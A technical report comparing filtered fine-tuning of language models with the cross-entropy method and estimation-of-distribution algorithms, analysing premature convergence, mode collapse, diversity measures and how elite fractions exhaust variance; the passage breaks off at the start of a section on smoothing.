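# Premature Convergence in Filtered Fine-Tuning: What Evolutionary Optimization Predicts About Mode Collapse

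## Filtered fine-tuning, evolutionary search and premature convergence

Filtered fine-tuning is a way to improve a language model by training it on a selection of its own outputs. The developer samples many answers from the model, scores them, discards the low-scoring ones and trains the model on the rest, once or over several rounds. Optimization researchers have run nearly the same loop since the 1990s, in the cross-entropy method and in estimation-of-distribution algorithms. They know a good deal about premature convergence, a failure in which the samples become alike before the search has found the best solution. People who work with language models complain of a problem that looks similar, called mode collapse, in which a model gives much the same answer every time.

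### The loop

Given a text, called the prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every text that might follow. It works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂), and so on to the last token. The model thus defines a distribution over answers to each prompt, and asking it a question draws one sample. How much repeated samples can differ depends partly on the temperature, a number that flattens the distribution when raised and sharpens it when lowered.

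Suppose a model answers the prompt "What is 17 + 26?" eight times, giving 43 three times, 33 three times (by failing to carry the 1), and 42 and 44 once each. A checker gives the three correct answers a reward of 1 and the others 0. The developer keeps the three correct answers and adjusts the model's weights to make them more probable, using the same loss function as in training on human-written examples. This completes one round. The kept count is 3, and the elite fraction, the share of samples kept, is 3/8. Keeping 3,000 answers out of 8,000 would give the same elite fraction but a thousand times the kept count, and the two quantities have different effects.

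The three correct texts may use different methods. Two might add the units first and carry the one, while the third goes from 17 to 37 and then to 43. The checker scores only the final number, so the method is a neutral trait, a feature of the output that does not affect its reward. Training on the three texts still teaches the model to favor carrying by two to one.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied filtered fine-tuning to GPT-J, a now outdated six-billion-parameter model. GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums. After 16 rounds of training on its own working that led to correct answers, it got 89.5% of one- to five-digit sums right, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 examples without any working.

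### The versions and their names

Researchers have invented the loop several times over, with variations:

- Expert iteration comes from Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, who had a network imitate the moves of a slow tree search in the board game Hex, then used the better network to guide the search. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) carried the idea over to language models that search for proofs.
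- STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", takes one worked answer per problem, keeps it if the result is right, and retrains the original model in every round.
- RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning, draws K answers to each prompt, keeps the best one and trains the current model on it, until the reward stops rising. It comes from Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*.
- Rejection sampling fine-tuning got its name from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They drew up to 100 solutions per problem, kept the correct ones, removed near-duplicates and trained once.
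- ReST, reinforced self-training, samples once and then trains several times behind a rising reward threshold, so that each training set is better and smaller than the one before. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, used it for translation. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified it to a right-or-wrong reward and a fresh start from the base model in each round.
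- Best-of-n distillation starts from best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward, with no training at all. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n would have picked.

These models are now outdated, but the recipes are still in use, and some of their differences affect variety. Yuan and colleagues remove duplicates, which stops a common solution from crowding out a rare one in the training set. When each round starts again from the base model, earlier rounds can reduce the new model's variety only through the data they supply, whereas RAFT also carries over the narrowed weights.

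The best-of-n version shows most clearly how rounds of filtering compound. Sessa and colleagues note that best-of-n sampling from a best-of-n distribution is the same as best-of-n² sampling from the original. If training copied the filtered distribution perfectly, three mild rounds of best-of-4 would have the same effect as one much stricter round of best-of-64.

They also distinguish two ways of fitting a model to the filtered answers, which differ in the direction of the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ordinary supervised training on the kept samples minimizes the forward divergence, which pushes the model to cover everything in the target. Minimizing the backward divergence pushes the model towards the target's peaks and can make entropy collapse. Since filtered fine-tuning uses the forward divergence, this suggests that the filter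 and the limited number of samples are more likely causes of collapse than the loss function.

### Where the step sits in training

A language model first learns to predict an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into something people can use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into imitating example answers, tuning towards the answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. When tuning towards preferences, a reward model usually scores the answers. This is a second network that learns from human judgements of which answer is better. Filtered fine-tuning can follow any of these stages.

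Lambert calls filtered fine-tuning "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference tuning. Successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, but developers have released no clear account of the training settings, and they have not agreed on which prompts to use or whether to mix in samples from other models. The selection rule also varies. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four answers to each, taking the best answer per prompt keeps one answer for every prompt. Taking the five best answers overall keeps two for one prompt and none for another, so the latter prompt drops out of training.

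Filtered fine-tuning is in current use. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes it as the third of four stages in training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. The developers kept 600,000 correct reasoning samples from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and added about 200,000 samples of other kinds. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call the method standard for training language-model agents, but worry mainly that it discards failed attempts at hard tasks that may be partly right. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes using it between two stages of reinforcement learning, with four attempts per question and about a million examples kept. One of that project's filters favours questions on which the attempts agree.

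Sometimes the samples come from models related to the one being trained. *MintAct* (2026), which builds an agent that operates phones, computers and websites, trained a separate specialist for each domain by reinforcement learning, filtered the specialists' successes and trained one general model on them. This is filtered fine-tuning in a looser sense, because the general model did not produce the data.

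### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good solutions to a problem by trial and selection. In its classical form, it keeps a population of candidates, discards the poor ones and makes new ones by altering or combining the survivors. It requires only a score for each candidate, called its fitness, and no explanation of why the candidate is good.

An estimation-of-distribution algorithm (EDA) evolves the mechanism that generates solutions instead of maintaining a lasting population (Krejca and Witt, 2018, *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*). One of the simplest EDAs, the univariate marginal distribution algorithm, searches for the best string of zeros and ones. Its model is a list of the probabilities of a 1 at each position, all starting at one half. In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of strings, keeps the best few, and sets each probability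 to the share of ones at that position among the strings it kept. Then it discards the strings and draws again. A close relative moves each probability only part of the way to the new value, a precaution this report calls smoothing.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) follows the same plan and is best known for problems with continuous quantities. Reuven Rubinstein devised it in 1997 to estimate the probabilities of rare events, and later saw that finding an excellent solution by chance is also a rare event. As Cunha (2021) describes in *Enhancing the performance of a bistable energy harvesting device*, the method alternates between sampling candidates from a distribution and refitting the distribution to the elite, the highest-scoring candidates. Over the rounds, the centre of the distribution moves towards the optimum and its spread shrinks, until ideally the distribution is concentrated at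 the best solution.

### Convergence, premature convergence and mode collapse

So these algorithms are meant to narrow a model's output. Krejca and Witt describe the ideal end state of an EDA as a model that produces only optimal solutions, and Dong and colleagues describe the equivalent for RAFT as a language model that gives the highest-reward answer to each prompt with probability 1. The model in the arithmetic example loses variety when it stops answering 33, but that loss is not a problem.

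Premature convergence is the loss of variation before the search has reached the best available solution. In the bit-string algorithm, suppose that the best string has a 1 in seventh place, but every string the algorithm keeps in some early round happens to have a 0 there. The probability of a 1 in that place drops to zero and stays there, because no later sample can contain one. A language model hardly ever assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a developer who draws thirty samples will almost certainly miss an answer that turns up once in ten million.

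Establishing premature convergence requires evidence that variation has been lost and that a better solution was within reach. A stall alone is not enough. Zelikman and colleagues' loop eventually stopped solving new problems because a problem for which the model produces no correct answer adds nothing to the training set, however varied the wrong answers are. Singh and colleagues found that gains shrank after a couple of rounds, and suspected overfitting to a small set of problems.

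Mode collapse differs from premature convergence, though the two often occur together. The term describes a finished generative model that concentrates on few of the outputs it could or should produce, whatever process produced it. Suppose a model answers every request for a joke with the one joke its reward model scores highest. Its convergence was not premature, because the search found the output with the highest reward, but the model has still collapsed because it tells only one joke. This mismatch comes from an assumption of the older method, CEM, whose one requirement, according to Cunha, is that the problem have a single best solution. A sum has a single correct final number, but a request for a joke, a proof or advice usually has many good answers, and the people asking may want more than one.

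### Measuring variety

Four measures recur in the evidence. Entropy is the average surprise of a draw, −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outputs. It is 3 bits for eight equally likely answers and 0 for a model that always gives the same one. The number of distinct answers is counted over a fixed number of draws and depends on the rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single prompt on which each draw succeeds with probability q, it equals 1 − (1 − q)^k. The variance of the reward on that prompt is q(1 − q) when rewards are 0 or 1. It is greatest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails, since every answer then gets the same reward and a filter cannot choose between them.

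These can disagree. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 20% of draws, by B in 10% and by C in 10%, and makes the same mistake in the other 60%. After some training, it uses method A in half of its draws and makes the mistake in the other half.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.57 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Distinct outputs | 4 | 2 |
| Pass@4 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Variance of the reward | 0.24 | 0.25 |

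By the first two measures the model has narrowed badly. By the last two it has, if anything, opened up.

Yuan and colleagues found a real case of this in 2023, on grade-school math word problems. Over 100 samples per training question, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions, of which 5.25 were distinct, counting solutions as the same if they used the same list of equations. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct solutions, but only 2.78 distinct ones. This loss of variety reduced the benefit of training on filtered solutions. Training each model on its own filtered solutions raised the smaller model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, but the larger model scored 54.5% with this training and 54.6% without it. Sampling the larger model at a higher temperature recovered some variety, giving 4.77 distinct solutions per question and slightly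 fewer correct ones.

Pass@k at large k comes closest to detecting premature convergence, because it counts solutions that the model can still find, even if only rarely. For example, a model might go from solving one problem 50% of the time and another 10% of the time to always solving the first and never solving the second. Its average success rate on a single sample would rise from 30% to 50%, but its pass@10 would fall from about 83% to 50%.

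The claim that a model has lost variety is too vague to test. The theory of estimation of distribution algorithms (EDAs) makes more specific claims about which kinds of variation disappear, how fast they disappear for a given elite fraction and number of samples kept, and when a better solution is lost with them. The question is whether researchers find these same losses in language models, or whether the models narrow for other reasons.

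## How filtered fine-tuning matches the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) and filtered fine-tuning process a batch of samples in the same steps. With right-or-wrong rewards, they can keep exactly the same samples. Most of the differences come from the language model, which answers thousands of prompts with one set of weights and already gives many good answers before the first round.

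### The algorithm and its counterpart

CEM needs a distribution q with adjustable parameters, a score S, a batch size N and an elite fraction ρ. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) gives the algorithm shown in the left-hand column.

| Cross-entropy method | Filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 1. Draw N candidates from q | Sample answers to the prompts from the model |
| 2. Compute S for each candidate | Run a checker or a reward model on each answer |
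| 3. Set the threshold at the score of the ρN-th best candidate | Choose a pass mark, or rank the answers |
| 4. Keep every candidate at or above the threshold | Keep the answers that pass |
| 5. Choose the parameters that maximize the sum of ln q over the kept candidates | Train on the kept answers with the usual supervised loss |
| 6. Return to step 1 with the new q | Run another round, or stop |

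de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, use it to find a hidden string of ten bits, 1111100000, when the only feedback is how many bits of a guess are right. They draw 50 strings per round and keep the top tenth, and the probability of a 1 starts at 0.5 in every position. After one round the threshold is 7 correct bits, and the ten probabilities are 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 1, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0. The threshold reaches 9 in the second round and 10 in the third, by which time every probability is 0 or 1 and the model can produce only the right string.

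Four of the ten positions had already frozen after the first round, based on about five strings. They froze at the right values, but steps 1 to 6 don't guarantee that. De Boer and colleagues therefore recommend smoothing, which means moving only part of the way to the new fit. They found that moving 40% to 90% of the way worked best.

With pass/fail rewards, step 3 can let every answer through, including the wrong ones. Suppose a developer samples 50 answers to one prompt with ρ at 0.1, so the threshold is the fifth-best score. If eight answers are right, the threshold is 1 and CEM keeps all eight, just as a developer who keeps every correct answer would. If only three are right, the threshold is 0 and CEM trains on all 50, while the developer's fixed pass mark would keep only the three correct answers. So the two filters agree whenever the success rate is above the elite fraction, and the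 fixed pass mark is clearly better when the rate is below it.

### Why the training step is the same fit

Step 5 is where the columns look least alike, with a formula from statistics on one side and neural-network training on the other. In fact the objective is identical. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

ln p(y | x) = Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

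Supervised training adjusts the weights to raise the sum of this quantity over a set of example texts. Step 5 does the same, with the kept answers as the examples. De Boer and colleagues likewise describe the CEM update as a maximum-likelihood estimate from the elite samples alone.

In the sum 17 + 26 from the previous section, two of the three kept answers carried the one and the third used another method. If a is the model's probability of carrying, given a correct answer, fine-tuning maximizes 2 ln a + ln(1 − a). The maximum is at a = 2/3, so the best fit copies the proportions in the kept set, including any imbalance that arose by chance.

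*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes training on records of an agent's work whose final program passed every test. The training set can contain the same record several times, and each copy enters the loss separately, so repeated records get more weight without adding new solutions. A thousand training examples made from a hundred distinct successes therefore have the same sampling error as a hundred examples.

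CEM's use of log-likelihood comes from its origin in estimating rare events. The ideal distribution to sample from next is the current one with everything below the threshold removed and the rest rescaled to add up to 1. The model may not be able to represent this distribution exactly, so CEM looks for the one it can represent with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal. This is equivalent to maximizing the average log-likelihood of samples from the ideal distribution, and the elite samples serve as those samples.

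### The expectation-maximization reading

Expectation-maximization (EM) is a standard way to fit a statistical model when part of the data is hidden. The E-step uses the current model to estimate the hidden part, and the M-step refits the model as if that estimate were observed data. *A view of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms through the lens of Expectation-Maximization* (Brookes, Busia and colleagues, 2019) shows that a large class of EDAs follows this pattern, with the good solution as the hidden data.

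They start from the goal of raising the average score, L(θ) = ln Σ p(z | θ) f(z), where z is a candidate, θ stands for the model's parameters and f(z) is a score that is never negative. For any distribution r over candidates,

L(θ) ≥ Σ r(z) ln[p(z | θ) f(z)] + H(r),

where H is entropy. The E-step chooses r to make the two sides equal. The solution is the current model reweighted by score, r(z) ∝ p(z | θ) f(z), and with a pass/fail score this is simply the model's own distribution over passing answers. The M-step holds r fixed and finds the θ that maximizes the right-hand side. In practice no one can list every candidate, so an EDA draws samples zᵢ from the current model and maximizes Σ f(zᵢ) ln p(zᵢ | θ) instead. This makes it a Monte Carlo version of EM. When f is 1 for kept samples and 0 for the others, the formula is step 5 again. The derivation assumes nothing about the kind of model,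 so it covers neural networks as well as lists of bit probabilities.

With unlimited samples, EM guarantees that no round lowers the average score. CEM has this guarantee only within each round, because f changes when the threshold moves. Filtered fine-tuning with a fixed pass mark keeps f the same, so in this respect it fits the EM theory better than CEM does. But the guarantee covers only the average score, so a model that always gives the same correct answer satisfies it as well as one that gives fifty different correct answers.

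In this scheme, smoothing means moving only a fraction γ of the way from the old parameters to the new fit. Brookes and colleagues show that, for the common families of distributions, this is equivalent to adding a prior belief in the old parameters, with a weight of 1/γ − 1 relative to the new data. At γ = 0.2, the old model has four times the weight of the latest batch.

Language model researchers arrived at EM by a different route. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, treat the correct final answer as the observed data and the reasoning that leads to it as the hidden part. The E-step needs samples of the model's reasoning, given that the answer is correct. Sampling freely and discarding the failures provides these samples, and fine-tuning on the rest is the M-step. Singh and colleagues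 had already made this connection in 2023. Yao and colleagues also criticize the practice of drawing the same number of samples for every prompt, because it yields many accepted answers to easy prompts and few to hard ones. They instead set the number of samples for each prompt, partly according to how often the model succeeded on it, and training converged two to four times as fast as with ordinary RAFT.

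### *Follow the Winners* and the wider family

de Vries and colleagues go furthest in applying CEM to language models. Their algorithm stores recent answers and their rewards in a buffer. For each update it draws many small groups of C answers from the buffer, keeps the top K of each group and takes a gradient step that makes the winners more likely. If there is a single group as large as the buffer, this is the CEM filter exactly. If each group has two answers and one wins, it is binary tournament selection, a standard device in genetic algorithms.

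Small groups make the filter softer, even at the same elite fraction. Their formula for the chance of selection gives these shares of the training examples for a buffer of 100 answers, with a quarter kept either way:

| Rank of the answer | Top 25 of all 100 | Best of each random group of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4% | 4% |
| 25th | 4% | 1.7% |
| 50th | 0 | 0.5% |
| 75th | 0 | 0.06% |

The grouped filter favors the very best answers over the merely good, yet it leaves middling answers in the training data.

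De Vries and colleagues compare their algorithm with others by treating each as a preference rule that tilts the model's distribution towards better answers, followed by a step that fits the model to the tilted distribution. In RAFT, the group contains every answer to one prompt, one answer wins and the buffer empties after each prompt. Best-of-n distillation, in the version they discuss, selects in the same way but fits the model with a different objective. ReST uses a threshold that rises over time. Two methods outside filtered fine-tuning also fit the scheme. Direct preference optimization (DPO) corresponds to a rule about which of two answers wins, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's, and makes above-average answers more likely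 and below-average ones less likely. De Vries and colleagues derive its update as an approximation to a rule for picking one winner from a group, with weights that grow exponentially with reward.

Some of these classifications are loose. STaR appears as a method that keeps the top answer, but it has only one answer per problem, so its filter is better described as a pass mark. Singh and colleagues' simplified ReST appears under rising thresholds, but its reward is right-or-wrong, so the threshold cannot rise. Unlike CEM, DPO and GRPO learn from bad answers as well as good ones.

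The shared framework pays off in a result about noisy rewards. Suppose that the same answer can earn different rewards on different occasions, as when an agent acts in an unpredictable environment. For each method, de Vries and colleagues ask what guaranteed reward would be worth as much to the selection rule as the noisy one. The difference between this figure and the answer's true average is its risk offset. For GRPO the offset is zero, so noise neither helps nor harms an answer on average. For a filter that keeps K of C, assuming normally distributed rewards, the offset is approximately

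(μ − t) × (s / √(s² + σ²) − 1),

where μ is the answer's average reward, σ the size of its noise, t the typical reward needed to survive the filter and s the spread of that threshold. Greater noise pulls the answer's apparent value towards t but never past it, so the offset is bounded. The ratio K/C sets t. A filter that keeps half or more puts it at or below the average of the buffer, and a strict filter puts it above. DPO behaves like the filter that keeps one of two.

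A strict filter can therefore favor an answer with a lower average reward over a better, more consistent one. Suppose typical answers earn a reward of 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Answer A always earns 5.5. Answer B averages 4, with a standard deviation of 5. Against one typical answer, A wins 69% of the time and B wins 42%. Against three typical answers, with only one winner, A wins 33% of the time and B wins 36%. de Vries and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation with one good option and one that was worse on average but very noisy. The filter that kept one of four samples settled on the noisy option, while the noise largely did not affect the filter that kept three of four. GRPO found the good option as long as they lowered its learning rate as the noise grew.

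Pass/fail rewards remove the trap, because the average reward is the success rate and every one of these rules ranks the answer with the higher success rate first. The difficulty is then ties. When all the answers in a group are right, their rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. A filter that must keep K answers picks at random among the tied ones and trains on those. If two options almost always succeed, with rates 0.001 apart, selection favors the better one by a factor of at most 1.001, while the effect of the random picks is undiminished. When there are fewer than K successes, the filter fills the remaining places with failures, as happened in one run on the puzzle game Sokoban.

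### Filters in use, and the pull towards easy prompts

Developers use four main filters, and only one of them works like step 3 of CEM.

| Filter | Elite fraction as the model improves | Fate of a hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer per prompt | Constant | Keeps its place, even if its best answer is poor |
| Top share, pooled over prompts | Constant | Can drop out entirely |
| Fixed pass mark | Rises with the success rate | Contributes as many examples as it has successes |
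| Rising threshold | Depends on the schedule | Drops out as the threshold passes its best answers |

CEM discards the same share of samples in every round, however good they have become. With a fixed pass mark, the elite fraction is the model's success rate, so if success on a prompt rises from 10% to 90%, the share of answers discarded falls from 90% to 10%. If the model fitted the distribution of passing answers exactly, one round would remove every wrong answer and later rounds would discard nothing. Predictions about how CEM narrows at a constant elite fraction therefore apply most directly to filters that keep the best answers to each prompt or a fixed share of the pooled answers, and to thresholds that keep rising.

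The fixed pass mark tilts the training set towards what the model can already do. If the model draws ten answers each to an easy prompt with a 90% success rate and a hard one with a 10% success rate, the kept set has on average nine answers to the easy prompt and one to the hard prompt. In 35% of such rounds, no answer to the hard prompt is kept. Keeping one correct answer per prompt would give the two prompts equal weight whenever both have at least one correct answer.

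Pooling graded rewards can do worse than this. Dambreville (2006), in *Cross-Entropy method*, builds a case with two conditions, which can stand for two prompts, and two possible actions in each. The actions have rewards of 0 and 1 in the first condition, and 2 and 3 in the second. CEM draws 100 samples, about half in each condition, and keeps the best ten overall. About 25 samples score 3, so all ten come from the second condition. The model learns the better action there but keeps choosing at random in the first condition, so its average reward stays at 1.75 instead of reaching 2. The first condition is left out because both its actions score lower than either action in the second, not because it is harder to learn.

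The five-prompt example in Lambert's textbook has a milder form of the same defect. Pooling dropped one prompt, whose best answer had a reward of 0.6, and kept another prompt's second-best answer, which had a reward of 0.7. Reward models don't necessarily score different questions on the same scale, so this gap may not reflect a difference in quality. Lambert's accompanying exercises pair each filter with a control that keeps the same number of answers at random, which shows whether the rewards contribute anything.

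A developer can also correct the imbalance after filtering by dividing each prompt's contribution by its number of correct answers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that averaging the log-likelihood gradient over only the successful answers gives the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate. Dividing the same sum by the number of all answers drawn gives the gradient of the success rate. The logarithm is steeper near zero, so the same gain in success rate counts for more on a hard prompt than on an easy one.

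*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives the corresponding objective for several methods with pass/fail rewards. Rejection sampling with the per-prompt division approximately maximizes the logarithm of the success rate. REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement-learning rule, maximizes the success rate itself, and GRPO maximizes roughly twice the arcsine of its square root. The slope of each objective is the weight it gives to a small gain in success rate. For rejection sampling, the slope is about 10 at a 10% success rate and 1.1 at 90%. At both rates, it is 1 for REINFORCE and about 3.3 for GRPO.

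A sufficiently flexible model ends at 100% on every prompt under all of the curves, so Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one to another. But filtered fine-tuning usually stops long before that point, and the weighting determines which prompts have improved by then.

### Where the analogy is weakest

CEM looks for one solution to one problem, whereas a language model uses the same weights to produce a different distribution for every prompt. If each prompt had its own parameters, the theory of CEM would apply to each one separately, and the balance between easy and hard prompts would hardly matter. This is sometimes the case, as in a baseline from *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), where a robot-control model makes 30 attempts at each task and trains a separate set of adjustments on the successes. Such cases are the closest match to CEM, with a kept count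 of at most 30 in this example.

Because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, training on some prompts affects its answers to others. It can improve on a prompt it has never solved by learning from related ones, but a phrase that happens to dominate the kept answers to easy prompts can also spread to the rest. CEM describes a single search, so it covers neither effect. Dambreville's remedy is to rank samples within each condition, which he thought impractical when there are many conditions. Language-model developers can usually do this because they can sample the same prompt as often as they like. De Vries and colleagues point to an exception in agents that work on live systems, where no one can restore the starting state for another attempt.

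Narrowing also depends on the kind of model. A model that stores an independent probability for each bit, fitted to equal numbers of 000 and 111, assigns one half to every position and produces 010 as often as 000 or 111. To do well, it has to settle on one of the two strings. A language model can keep both because it conditions each token on the ones before it. Some of the narrowing in simple EDAs occurs because their models can't represent dependencies between bits, and there is no reason to expect that part in language models. Narrowing caused by the filter or by keeping few samples does not depend on this limitation.

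De Boer and colleagues advise that, to fit k parameters reliably, CEM needs more than k samples, and five to ten times k for typical problems. By that standard, a model with seven billion weights would need tens of billions of answers per round. The 800,000 or so examples used for DeepSeek-R1 are too few by a factor of tens of thousands. The kept answers are too few to determine the weights on their own, so the outcome also depends on the old weights, the length of training and the learning rate.

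Gradient training moves the model part of the way from its old state towards the fit, which makes it an incomplete M-step in the EM reading. Like smoothing, this should slow the loss of variety, but the resemblance is imperfect. Smoothing shifts every probability by the same fraction of the distance to the fit, while a gradient step can change the probabilities of some answers a lot and others hardly at all, including answers to prompts outside the training set. Many passes over a small kept set can also bring the model close to memorizing it, which leaves little of the smoothing effect.

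CEM's starting distribution is usually chosen for convenience, such as a probability of one half for every bit. Filtered fine-tuning starts from a model trained on much of the internet, which may already strongly favor one approach to a problem. The starting model has to be good because, as Davis and Recht stress, training on correct answers achieves nothing if neither the model nor the developer can produce one. A comparison of variety before and after fine-tuning should therefore use the starting model as its baseline, rather than an even spread over possible answers.

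The two methods also differ in the number of rounds. CEM runs until the threshold has stopped moving for several rounds, and its users expect the distribution to end on a single point. Language-model developers often stop after one to three rounds, so results about CEM's final state have little bearing on their models. Results about the loss of diversity per round are more useful. Even a few rounds can cause a large loss, as in the ten-bit example, which went from complete uncertainty to complete certainty in three rounds.

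Some recipes, including STaR, return to the original model before each round of training. In one way this makes them more like CEM, because an exact CEM fit also depends on the previous parameters only through the samples they produced. Gradient training then moves only part of the way from the original model to the exact fit, so the effect is like smoothing towards the starting distribution.

Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually a multiple β of the KL divergence. De Vries and colleagues include one in their algorithm, but plain CEM has no equivalent. The distribution that maximizes average reward minus this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), so two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio of probabilities. If the starting model produced one proof five times as often as another with the same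 reward, the ideal trained model does too, and any further concentration on the first proof must have come from the training procedure.

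## Theory: how the elite fraction uses up variance

Selection can only improve a model if its samples differ in quality, and each round makes them differ less. The elite fraction determines both how much a round improves the model and how much variation it removes. Both amounts have exact formulas when the samples are normally distributed and the score keeps rising in one direction. The total improvement over all rounds is then finite, even though the score has no maximum.

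### One round on a slope

Grahl (2007) gives the derivation in *Estimation of distribution algorithms in logistics*, having first published it with Stefan Minner and Franz Rothlauf in 2005. An EDA searches for the best value of a single number x. Its model is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its elite fraction is τ. There are so many samples that chance plays no part. The score always rises with x, as it would on the way to a distant optimum. Bosman and Grahl (2006) point out in *Matching Inductive Search Bias and Problem Structure in Continuous Estimation–of–Distribution Algorithms* that the steepness of the slope makes no difference, because the filter uses only the ranking of the samples and every rising function ranks them the same way.

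Keeping the top share τ means keeping every sample above a threshold. Let z be the distance of that threshold from the mean, in standard deviations, and φ(z) the height of the standard normal curve there. The kept samples have mean μ + d(τ)σ and variance c(τ)σ², where

d(τ) = φ(z) / τ

c(τ) = 1 + z·d(τ) − d(τ)²

The first formula comes from averaging x over the part of the curve above the threshold. The second starts from the average squared distance between the kept samples and the old mean, which is (1 + z·d)σ². Subtracting d²σ², the square of the distance the mean has moved, gives the variance around the new mean.

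Suppose the score is x itself, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the algorithm keeps the top quarter. Then z is 0.67, so the threshold is 56.7. With d at 1.27 and c at 0.24, the kept samples have an average of 62.7 and a standard deviation of 4.9, which are the starting values for the next round.

### Why the distance is finite

The second round also raises the mean by 1.27 standard deviations, but a standard deviation is now only 4.9 points. The gains over the first four rounds are 12.7, 6.2, 3.1 and 1.5 points, each about half the one before. The mean rises to 62.7, 69.0, 72.0 and 73.5, and never passes 75.

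In general, every round multiplies the standard deviation by √c, so the total distance is a geometric series:

σ₀ · d · (1 + √c + (√c)² + …) = σ₀ · d / (1 − √c)

Here σ₀ is the starting standard deviation. Grahl prints this result correctly, but the 2006 preprint by Bosman and Grahl swaps c and d in the final sum. The table gives d and the total distance in units of σ₀.

| Elite fraction τ | d | c | Total distance | Part covered in the first round | Rounds until the spread is below 1% of its start |
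|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 40% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 2.5 | 51% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.17 | 3.0 | 59% | 6 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 69% | 4 |

The formula does not depend on where the optimum is. If the optimum lies four starting standard deviations away, none of these four settings reaches it, and the search converges prematurely even though the slope has no local optimum to trap it.

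Bosman and Grahl demonstrate this on the function x², which has a single smooth valley with its minimum at 0. They started the samples between −10 and −5, and the variance went to zero before the samples reached the minimum. If the starting samples are evenly spread over that range, the minimum lies 5.2 standard deviations from their mean. Drawing more samples per round doesn't help here, because the limit already assumes infinitely many.

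The same loss of variance is useful near an optimum, where it concentrates the samples around the right answer. Grahl also analyses a distribution already centred on the peak and finds that keeping the best quarter of samples leaves only 3% of the variance, compared with 24% on the slope. Refitting by maximum likelihood shrinks the distribution in both cases, so a small variance alone does not show whether the search has reached the optimum. One remedy is to enlarge the variance after each fit.

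### Strict, lenient and soft filters

A strict filter uses up variance in fewer rounds than a lenient one, but it moves the mean further in total because each round shifts the mean more relative to the spread it removes. In one round, keeping the top half removes 64% of the variance and moves the mean by 0.80 standard deviations, while keeping the top 1% removes 90% and moves the mean by 2.67.

The algebra gives a simple rule for the exchange. If L is the total distance from the table and D the distance covered so far, both in starting standard deviations, the remaining spread is

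σ / σ₀ = 1 − D / L

For each tenth of the starting spread that is lost, the mean moves 0.20 standard deviations when the algorithm keeps the top half of the samples and 0.39 when it keeps the top 1%. Keeping 90% in each round preserves more variation per round, but the mean moves only 1.2 standard deviations in total. Stricter selection moves the mean further, with diminishing returns. Keeping the top 1% gives a total of 3.9, and doubling that would require keeping about one sample in 20 billion.

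All of this assumes that each round keeps many samples. The top 1% of 100 samples is a single point, which has no variance, so the search ends after one round, about 2.5 standard deviations from where it started. With a fixed number of samples, a stricter filter therefore also makes the fit noisier.

The table also assumes a sharp threshold. González, Lozano and Larrañaga (2002), in *Mathematical modelling of UMDAc algorithm with tournament selection*, had already found that the total distance is finite under binary tournament selection, a softer filter that keeps the better of two random samples. In one dimension, their formulas give a first-round gain of 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 for keeping the top half. The variance falls by 32% instead of 64%, and the total distance is 3.2 instead of 2.0.

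The same calculation gives a total of 3.4 for keeping the best of each random group of four, compared with 2.5 for keeping the top quarter of the whole batch. Groups of ten give 3.7, compared with 3.0 for the top tenth. Keeping the best of four answers to each prompt is a filter of this softer kind, so at the same elite fraction it should improve the model more slowly than a sharp threshold on the same scores, but by more in total.

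### Smoothing and the critical step size

Smoothing with a step size α below 1 may make the variation last long enough to prevent the stall, depending on what the algorithm averages.

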